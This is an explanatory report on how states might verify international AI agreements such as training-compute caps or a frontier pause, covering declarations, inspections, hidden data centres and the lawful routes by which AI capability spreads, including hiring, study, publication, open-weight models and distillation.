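# Verifying international AI agreements when AI capabilities spread mostly by lawful and unobserved routes

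## What is an AI agreement, and what does verifying it involve?

An international AI agreement is a commitment between two or more states about how they, and the companies and laboratories on their territory, develop or use artificial intelligence. Verification means checking, by agreed or national means, whether a party complies. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, where states have practised verification for decades. They have yet to do so for AI, because no treaty with verified limits on advanced AI exists. So far, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September. President Trump also said the two countries had agreed on some controls on AI at a November summit in Shenzhen, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترامب* (2026).

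### What states might agree on

The least demanding proposals would only require states to notify one another when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more demanding example, a duty to test each new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) for how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests indicated an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show through further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model at large scale.

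A limit on training applies before the model exists. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Engineers measure the size of that computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. An agreement might forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Such a cap slows AI but doesn't stop it because, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, developers can go on improving their data and algorithms while staying under the cap.

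The most demanding proposal is a halt to frontier AI development. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They stop frontier development in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Under the terms of the pause described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft agreement that combines controls on chips with a ban on research likely to advance frontier capabilities. The reason for combining them is the same as Finke's, that progress would continue by other means if only chips were controlled.

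In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues set aside agreements about beliefs and intentions, which can't be checked because they leave nothing to observe. They also set aside agreements that hardly need checking because everyone can see whether they have been kept, such as a promise to publish a model. Verification matters for agreements about conduct that leaves traces a party could try to hide.

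### From rule to response

States want verification because a state that halts AI development while its rival continues can end up at a serious disadvantage. Each can foresee this, so neither halts, even where both would prefer that both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Harack and colleagues note that players can escape it when they expect to deal with each other repeatedly and can detect and punish each other's cheating. Verification is how states detect that cheating. According to UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, verification also aims to deter states that might otherwise cheat and to build confidence among the parties.

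Verifying an agreement usually starts with a rule, followed by a declaration, a check, a judgement and a response. For a cap on training, the rule has to be exact enough for two governments that distrust each other to read it the same way, such as "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP". Baker and colleagues stress that proof of compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose, which in this case is keeping people safe. Each party then makes a declaration, its own report of the activities, sites or stocks that the agreement covers. For a training cap, the declaration would list the party's data centres, the chips in each, and the training runs carried out there.

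Harack and colleagues call the state that must demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and the body that assesses it, which may be another state or an international agency, the Verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually has both roles. They assume that the Prover will try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks, and that it will cheat wherever it expects to go unnoticed.

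Evidence from a check rarely settles whether a state has complied, so someone has to judge it. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by telling legislators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", only procedures good enough for the job. A refusal to cooperate also counts as evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state that refuses checks under an AI agreement could be presumed to have violated it, as in nuclear non-proliferation practice.

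The response to a violation is the least settled step. Finke lists sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council, and a more ambitious scheme in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. Without such keys, Finke expects a violation to hurt the violator mainly by damaging its reputation. In Gan's model, the injured state restarts its own development. This works only if that state learns of the violation while it can still catch up, so an accurate but slow check may be of little use.

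### A declared data centre and a hidden one

Suppose a state declares one data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Inspectors count 20,000 chips, check the logs and find no training run above the cap. The state also secretly runs another 20,000 chips in a disused mine. Its declaration is correct, because every item in it is true, but incomplete, because it leaves out the second site.

If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 20,000 together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks. Inspectors could visit the declared site every month and find it in order every time without detecting this computation.

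Completeness is harder to check than correctness because the Verifier knows where to find a declared item but not an omitted one. The Verifier can confirm a declared data centre by visiting it. To confirm that there is no undeclared one, the Verifier has to rule out sites across a whole country, and a search that finds nothing only makes a hidden site somewhat less likely.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI in this way. For declared uses of AI chips, the Verifier checks whether the state produced its models as it claims and whether they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it checks whether declared activity explains everything the known data centres did (compute accounting), and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A state can also cheat inside a data centre it has declared by leaving a training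 run out of the log, which the mine example does not cover.

### Satellites and inspectors

States look for omissions in two main ways. One is national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other methods that a state uses without the other side's consent. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorise these methods and forbid each party to interfere with the other's. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest infrared imaging to detect the heat of a large computing site, estimates of its electricity use, customs records of chip imports and reports of unusual payments. They also describe how a state could evade each method, such as by putting the data centre underground and pumping its heat into a lake, building it within a power plant, or spreading the chips over many small sites.

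Inspections need the other side's permission but give a much closer view. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, describes a low-technology version in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, check them for tampering and leave cameras behind. States could begin this almost at once with existing technology. Later, chips that report their own location or use might do some of this work.

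Inspectors ordinarily visit declared sites, so they mainly test whether declarations are correct. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any facility in any member state, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. A United Nations report described the convention's verification arrangements as the most far-reaching in any disarmament agreement up to that time, but according to Scher, no party has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Part of the general difficulty is that access exposes secrets as well as violations. Harack and colleagues treat this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political problem for some of the agreements they study.

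How much verification a treaty needs depends on how easily a state can hide what the treaty limits. Harack and colleagues observe that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no cooperative verification because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up from one another.

### What goes into a capable model

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations or in chips. In Scher's assessment, chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. When Harack and colleagues wrote, the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. The chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, and according to Scher, only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced ones.

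Algorithms are the methods developers use to design and train a model. Better ones raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. They exist as code, published papers and ideas in people's heads. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but often not much. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half came from work that needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Scher regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most consequential innovations give different benefits at different scales, so a group that wants to push the frontier will eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Nobody has publicly established how much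 the shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

The data from which a model learns, such as text, images and code, is also easy to copy and has no fixed location. Inspectors can examine a dataset once a developer shows it to them, but they have no similarly direct way to know whether they have seen all of the developer's data.

Skilled people are the remaining input, and they are hard to classify. They have addresses and employers, and they are few, so a Verifier might in principle keep track of them. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development, with a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. But their value lies partly in tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with others who have it and which nobody has fully written down. An experienced engineer may recognise within hours that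 a training run is going wrong, yet be unable to write down how to tell. An inspector can count a laboratory's staff and still not know whether any of them can make such judgements.

People may also become less important. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Such software is very easy to copy and much harder to detect than a human researcher, though monitoring it closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

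### Diffusion, theft and violation

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use advanced AI from those who have it to others. Gan uses "diffusion" more narrowly to mean the transfer of knowledge from the frontier to a follower, and models it as closing a fixed fraction of the gap between them each month. In this model, diffusion is fastest when the follower is far behind and stops when the follower catches up. Neither definition covers what the follower discovers through its own research, even if it arrives at the same method.

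A lawful channel is a way for AI capabilities to spread that breaks no law where it happens. Examples include an engineer taking a job abroad, a student going home after finishing a doctorate, and a company releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The definition depends on place because one country may forbid a transfer that another allows.

An invented case shows how diffusion, crime and breach of an agreement differ. An engineer leaves a leading laboratory for a company in a rival state, taking only what she learned through years of work. This is lawful diffusion, and much of what spreads is tacit knowledge. If she had secretly copied the laboratory's model parameters before leaving, that would be theft. If her new employer then uses a front company to obtain chips in violation of export controls, that is smuggling. None of these acts breaches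 an agreement that caps training. The employer breaches the agreement when it starts a training run above the cap, even if it invented every method itself and bought every chip openly.

An agreement could also restrict publication or the sharing of methods directly. Scher's options for a halt include measures to stop the spread of algorithms and data. The parties would then have to prohibit conduct that is now legal and, for most researchers, routine.

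Lawful routes can be partly visible. A conference paper is public, although nobody records which readers understood it well enough to use it. Unlawful routes can also go unobserved, since a theft may not be noticed for years.

To decide how urgently to look for the chips in the mine, and how soon a hidden run could matter, the Verifier has to estimate what their owners can do with 20,000 chips. That depends on methods and people that may have reached the country through ordinary hiring, study and reading, and the state could declare all its data centres without mentioning any of them. What can states verify when the inputs to AI capability move legally and without a record?

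## By which lawful routes do AI capabilities spread?

The lawful routes by which AI capabilities spread depend first on how the inputs travel and how complete they are when they arrive. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that halves the compute a model needs. A rival might learn only that such a saving is possible, which is enough to know where to look. It might learn the method in outline, or obtain the full recipe, including the code, data and settings that make it work. Or it might hire an engineer who knows which versions the laboratory tried and abandoned. Knowing what fails is a form of tacit knowledge, and it can save the rival months of experiments.

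### Papers and code

Methods spread fastest through publication. AI researchers often post a paper online before any journal or conference has accepted it, and anyone can read it the same day. Citations show some of the method's later use, but miss anyone who tries it without citing the paper. Some work also goes unnoticed by people who can't read the language it is published in. *AI entanglements*, a survey of European-Chinese ties by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that roughly 80% of China's AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals.

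A paper is often not enough to reproduce its result. Edward Raff reported in 2019 that attempts to replicate 255 machine-learning papers succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which recounts these figures, cautions that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Some of the difference may therefore come from the quality of the papers.

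Still, the history of technology suggests that contact matters. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None built one from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had dealt directly with people who already had a working laser.

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, and *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to machine learning. Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes from running the code and watching how it behaves. Collective knowledge is a field's shared habits, such as common training tricks that go unexplained.

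Li and colleagues define a paper's tacit knowledge as the set of programming decisions that an AI agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can with more material. They built an agent that gets this material in stages, starting with the code of the papers that the target paper cites, then the results of its own test runs, and finally the code and test runs of a wider group of similar papers. They had it reproduce 40 recent papers, and on average its versions performed about 10% worse than the official code.

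Software can evidently recover much of what people once had to ask the author. But the definition excludes any decision that can't be settled from public code, even all of it, and a rival would have to hire someone to get that knowledge. The agent also learns by running its code repeatedly, whereas a developer trying to reproduce a frontier training run has much less public code to compare with and may be able to afford only a few attempts.

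### Hiring

Engineers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, and can apply it to problems that published papers don't mention. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) traces how research topics spread among computer science departments. In 88 cases, 37% of those examined, a department took up a topic by hiring someone who had already worked on it. This may be an undercount, because the method identifies topics only by words in paper titles. Even so, hiring is clearly not the only way that topics spread.

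Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records to track the moves of AI workers among some 16,000 US firms from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when the companies they hired from had invested in AI, and the gain was two to three times the equivalent for traditional information technology. The gain was large when the previous employer had few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, and small otherwise, so the number of hires is a poor measure of how much knowledge has moved.

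Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, selected about 2,000 leading AI scientists by a citation index and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers into jobs in the United States. Firms that hired these people became 8–13% more productive, and the effect grew over time, although the authors call their results preliminary. Both of these studies measure business performance, but a retailer can become more productive by hiring AI specialists without coming closer to training a frontier model.

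A whole team's worth of experience can move from one frontier developer to another within a year. Over the past year, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, which builds models for the Chinese company ByteDance, and roughly 30 of them joined its competitor Tencent, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). One of them, Feng Jiashi, led Seed's basic research on computer vision and now heads a Tencent team working on models that handle images as well as text.

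Employers, tax offices and immigration authorities each hold part of the record of such moves, and many workers publish their own careers on sites such as LinkedIn. Researchers can assemble these profiles into large datasets, but with gaps where a Verifier would most want to look. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They kept only moves between firms with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia), so an engineer's move from an American company to a Chinese one does not appear in their network.

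Within those markets, AI hiring has become more concentrated. The top tenth of firms took 73.0% of incoming AI workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. But the leading firms keep changing, so a list of employers to monitor would soon be out of date. In an average year, 27.4% of the most central US firms dropped out of the central group, compared with 9.5% in the network for other workers.

More AI researchers have moved from China to the United States than the other way. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States that year, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign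 AI researchers*, 2026). Beijing has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek (Semafor, *China's AI talent war heats up*).

### Students and returning graduates

Study abroad spreads capabilities more slowly. A doctoral student spends years inside a research group and learns how its members choose problems, find errors and decide when to give up on an idea. Universities and visa offices know who enrolled and in which subject, so this is one of the better documented routes, though their records don't show what a student learned. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese enrolment in US higher education, in all subjects, peaked at 372,000 in 2019.

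*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows 100 researchers who took their first degree in China and were at US institutions in 2019. They were all the people who fit that description in an earlier sample of 675 researchers, who had written 175 papers drawn at random from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share of returnees could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

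A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of those ten, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta. In July 2026 his company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Public accounts disagree on when Yang, one of the field's best-known returnees, moved back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang give 2023, while the newspaper says he went back after finishing his doctorate in 2019.

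More recently, fewer AI researchers seem to be leaving China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* describes a study by the think tank Carnegie China, which found that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the study's ranking of institutions, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

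NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from an institute at the University of Virginia, provides similar evidence. The United States trained about 30% of top AI researchers until 2016 and less than 20% after 2020. NSDPI also found that fewer of them stay after their training, which seems to conflict with the 87 out of 100. But Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group already at US institutions by 2019, whereas NSDPI covered everyone who had published at fifteen leading venues. Established researchers may well stay while newer ones leave or never come.

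The location of skilled people has shaped a computing technology before. After the Second World War, graduate students of the Japanese meteorologist Syono moved to the United States, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby moved to Sweden. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) uses these moves to help explain where computerised weather forecasting developed. It also cites DeepSeek as a modern counterexample, because the company reached the frontier with staff recruited in China, many of whom had never studied abroad. A Verifier who counted only returnees would miss such people.

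### Conferences and informal contact

At a conference, researchers can ask each other what they tried before the method they published and why they dropped it. NeurIPS drew roughly 25,000 people in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation, ahead of Google. Conferences can also lead to later job moves, and recruiters from a company with offices in both the US and China spoke to visitors in English and Chinese.

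Event organisers keep a list of participants and a programme, but the conversations leave no record, and a useful hint can pass in minutes. There is little evidence of how much people learn this way. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), scientists reported which work had influenced them, and their answers suggest that sharing a location exposes people to ideas far from their own. But people remember their influences imprecisely, and the finding concerns universities, where people meet for years.

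Politics can interrupt these meetings. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that NeurIPS issued rules in 2026 that appeared to exclude Chinese interests, then reversed them after four days and apologised. The China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers at that year's conference when it assesses scientists. An analyst interviewed for CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) expects restrictions to stop tacit knowledge from spreading, and to fall mainly on students and mid-career engineers, since prominent researchers have the connections to keep moving.

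### Co-authors and joint laboratories

Co-authors work through failures together, and can learn more from each other than they put in the paper. MERICS warns that knowledge may pass during the research as well as through publication. It counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in China and one in Europe, and British institutions took part in about 47% of them. Joint papers rose from about 5% to 10% of Europe's AI output between 2017 and 2021, and from 6% to 8% of China's.

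These collaborations are easy to find once the paper is published, because it lists names and institutions, but by then the authors have already exchanged what they know. Checking official partnership records would not uncover the collaborations sooner, since most of the papers involved no formal agreement between institutions. MERICS also suspects that many of the authors based in Europe are Chinese students or postdoctoral researchers. The same person may therefore appear in one dataset as a student abroad and in another as a European collaborator, and adding the figures for each route would count that person twice.

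China and the United States are each other's largest partners in AI research, with 64,325 joint publications between 2010 and 2021 in one database that MERICS cites. Collaboration is rarer at the leading conferences. WIRED analysed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found that US and Chinese institutions worked together on about 3% of them, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

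Companies also open laboratories in each other's countries. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which dates from 1998, and a Google AI centre that opened there in 2017. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent have set up laboratories in California and around Seattle. Staff learn methods through daily work and keep that experience when they leave. Outsiders can see a laboratory's address, job notices and publications, but not the company's payroll or project records. Some foreign firms have also traded technology for access to the Chinese market, often without getting the return they hoped for, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*.

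### Investment and acquisition

The buyer of a whole company can obtain its code, its patents and, if they stay, its engineers. An investor with a small stake may see only progress reports, but those can show early which methods are working. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, studied such stakes for DIUx, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of US venture deals from 2015 to 2017, compared with an average of 6% from 2010 to 2015. The US government did not monitor venture investment then, and its committee on foreign investment reviewed only deals that gave a foreign investor control.

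The DIUx figure, which alarmed people, counts deals in which a Chinese investor took part. It doesn't measure how much of the money was Chinese or whether any knowledge changed hands. Brown and Singh themselves called venture investment a small part of China's investment in the United States. MERICS later found that investors from China and Hong Kong took part in at least 1.2% of AI investments in Europe between 2017 and 2022, while European investors took part in 3.7% of those in China. These figures don't refute the earlier ones, because they cover a different continent and mostly a later period, but they show that capital, and the access it buys, moves both ways.

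### The CSET account of China's transfer system

Hannas and Chang, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, wanted to correct the belief that China acquires foreign technology mainly by espionage. The legal transfers they list include conferences, enrolment at US universities, joint research, venture funds and the purchase of companies, while the illegal ones include hacking, breach of contract and copyright infringement. They call a transfer "extralegal" when outsiders cannot tell whether it was legal, because the organisations behind it usually escape outside scrutiny. Examples are talent recruitment programmes, technology transfer centres and business parks for returning scholars. Some extralegal transfers may therefore be lawful.

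Hannas and Chang drew on Chinese websites, which were often quite open. One state-guided association listed about 6,570 transfers of foreign know-how, including AI research originally from Iowa State University. A technology portal described 399 AI conferences that China had sponsored between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. When they searched for AI specialists chosen by the Thousand Talents Plan, the best-known recruitment programme, they stopped at 100 examples, most of them professors in the United States. Some programmes let participants keep their foreign jobs and send information to China, so a record of who had moved would miss them.

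Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI-related transfers "are not illegal", and that many transfers, possibly most, go unmonitored and unknown outside China. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020), a later CSET paper, likewise linked the legal and extralegal character of many routes to poor monitoring by Western intelligence agencies. The evidence establishes that the routes exist and that Chinese institutions use them deliberately, but not how much capability spreads through them. Hannas and Chang gave examples without trying to be exhaustive, and said they knew of no way to measure what each side gained from joint laboratories.

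Later writers have questioned the emphasis on a one-way flow. MERICS describes technology transfer with China as increasingly two-way, because Europe can now learn from Chinese research. Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy, sees the contest as one between research systems and warns that restrictions have reduced the openness that the American system depends on. *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023), CSET's own summary of its research, mentions talent programmes and collaborations without hedging but qualifies tacit knowledge transfers with "possibly". That caution seems right, because a recruitment programme leaves announcements and lists of names, but it is much harder to find out whether a recruit passed on anything that wasn't in published papers.

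### Open-weight models

Releasing an open-weight model gives anyone who downloads it a finished capability. The parameter files of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, total one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can deliver in a little over two hours. The recipient can then run the model on its own chips, or train it further for a particular purpose with far less compute than the original developer used. A state that has agreed to a cap on training can therefore obtain the product of a very large training run without carrying one out.

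The files do not contain the whole recipe. They reveal the model's structure, and developers often publish a technical report alongside them, but the training data and the record of failed experiments usually stay with the developer. A recipient can use and adapt the model without being able to build its successor. (Even a model whose parameters stay secret can pass on part of its ability through distillation, in which another developer trains a model on its outputs.)

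Hosting sites count downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million by January 2026, according to The Deep View. But one user may download a model many times, and people can copy the files from one machine to another without adding to any count. The developer cannot recall a model once others have copies.

Chinese and American developers now use each other's models. According to The Deep View, WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS papers found that Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that more than 60 papers by US authors used Qwen. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Qwen and on Moonshot's Kimi because these models perform well at low cost. American developers can also study Chinese methods in published papers. A member of the Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA.

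The table compares the routes. The speeds are rough, and those for hiring and study include the time people need to learn or to apply what they know.

| Route | What passes | Speed | Trace, and who holds it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Results and methods, sometimes most of the recipe | Same day | The public paper and its citations | Who used the method without citing it |
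| Hiring | Methods and judgement about what fails | Weeks to move, months to take effect | Employers, tax and immigration offices, online profiles | What the person knew and passed on |
| Students and returnees | Methods and judgement | Years | Universities and visa offices | What they learned, and often where they went next |
| Conferences and informal contact | Hints about results and failures | Minutes to days | Organisers' lists of participants | The conversations |
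| Co-authors and joint laboratories | Methods and judgement | Months to years | Published papers, companies' internal records | Work before publication, or never published |
| Investment and acquisition | An early view of results; in a purchase, code and perhaps staff | Months | Investors, companies, deal databases | What investors learned |
| Open-weight models | A finished capability without the full recipe | Hours | Download counts at hosting sites | Later copies and private use |

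## How much of the spread is lawful, and how much goes unseen?

Nobody has measured how much capability spreads by each of these routes. Researchers have had more success measuring how long followers take to match the leading models.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch takes the best one available each day and finds the last date on which the world's leading model was no better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

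Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on the raw scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, and the two ranges overlap. Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled test results and treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright.

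Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at about three months for January 2023 to October 2025 (3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate averaged over capability levels instead of days, so the rise from three months to four may not be real. The gap closed temporarily in 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, matched the best closed model.

In a separate analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison covers largely the same models as the open-weight one. The Chinese lag is longer, probably because it excludes American open-weight models and because Epoch used a stricter test, counting two models as level only if they scored within one point of each other.

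Later figures mostly fall between 4 and 8 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in hacking tests that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about 8 months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

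Observers disagreed in July about how capable Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one coding test. But the two government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

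The true gap may be longer than any of these figures. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Leading laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders can't test them.

### Why a lag does not identify a route

Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches an American model five months after its release. The laboratory's researchers might have read the right papers, hired someone who knew the method, trained on the American model's answers, received stolen files, found the method themselves, or bought more chips. The index would show the same five-month gap in every case. The table lists evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.

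| Explanation | Evidence for it | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The model uses methods that others published before its training began | The developer may have learned them elsewhere first |
| Hired staff | A method appears soon after someone who knew it arrives, and similar laboratories without such a recruit lack it | Laboratories recruit in areas they already plan to enter |
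| Distillation | The provider's access logs, or a model that repeats another model's favourite phrases | AI-written text is all over the web, so a model can pick up phrases by accident |
| Theft | Matching parameters or code, or traces of an intrusion | Someone who steals only an idea may leave neither |
| Independent discovery | Dated records of the experiments that led to the method | News that a rival has succeeded tells researchers where to look |
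| More compute | Chip counts and estimates of training compute | Chips may be hidden or rented, and better methods have a similar effect |

Companies hold most of this evidence. Outsiders have had to reason from what they know about compute, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful attempt. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute could stay close to the frontier: inventing better methods than theirs, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models.

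Epoch doubts that the poorer laboratories invent faster. DeepSeek has produced well-known methods of its own, but many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Testing ideas takes compute, and richer laboratories have more of it. They also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch suspects this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

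Copying clearly happens, sometimes from very little information. Academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, built a rival within seven months, though it scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a developer that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. If the lag is four to six months, that leaves one to three months to work out the method, so followers may often have started before the model they were following was public. Epoch also points out that richer laboratories copy and hire from poorer ones.

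Epoch counts gossip, hiring and reconstruction from public information all as copying. Estimating how much of the spread is lawful and how much goes unseen would require separate figures for each route, and no available data provides them.

Epoch gives most weight to distillation, though it calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 outputs of its reasoning model R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Of the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the largest scored 62.1% on a hard science test and the smallest 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A follower still has to build the systems in which a model learns reasoning by trial and error, and a leading laboratory can withhold its best model from outside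 users.

### Distillation and the law

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model through its paid interface, which the competitor's terms of service may forbid. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it described networks of resellers that mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

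Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic within a day of a new Claude release. The claims are specific, but only Anthropic and its partners can check the logs, and Anthropic campaigns for chip export controls, which it says such findings support.

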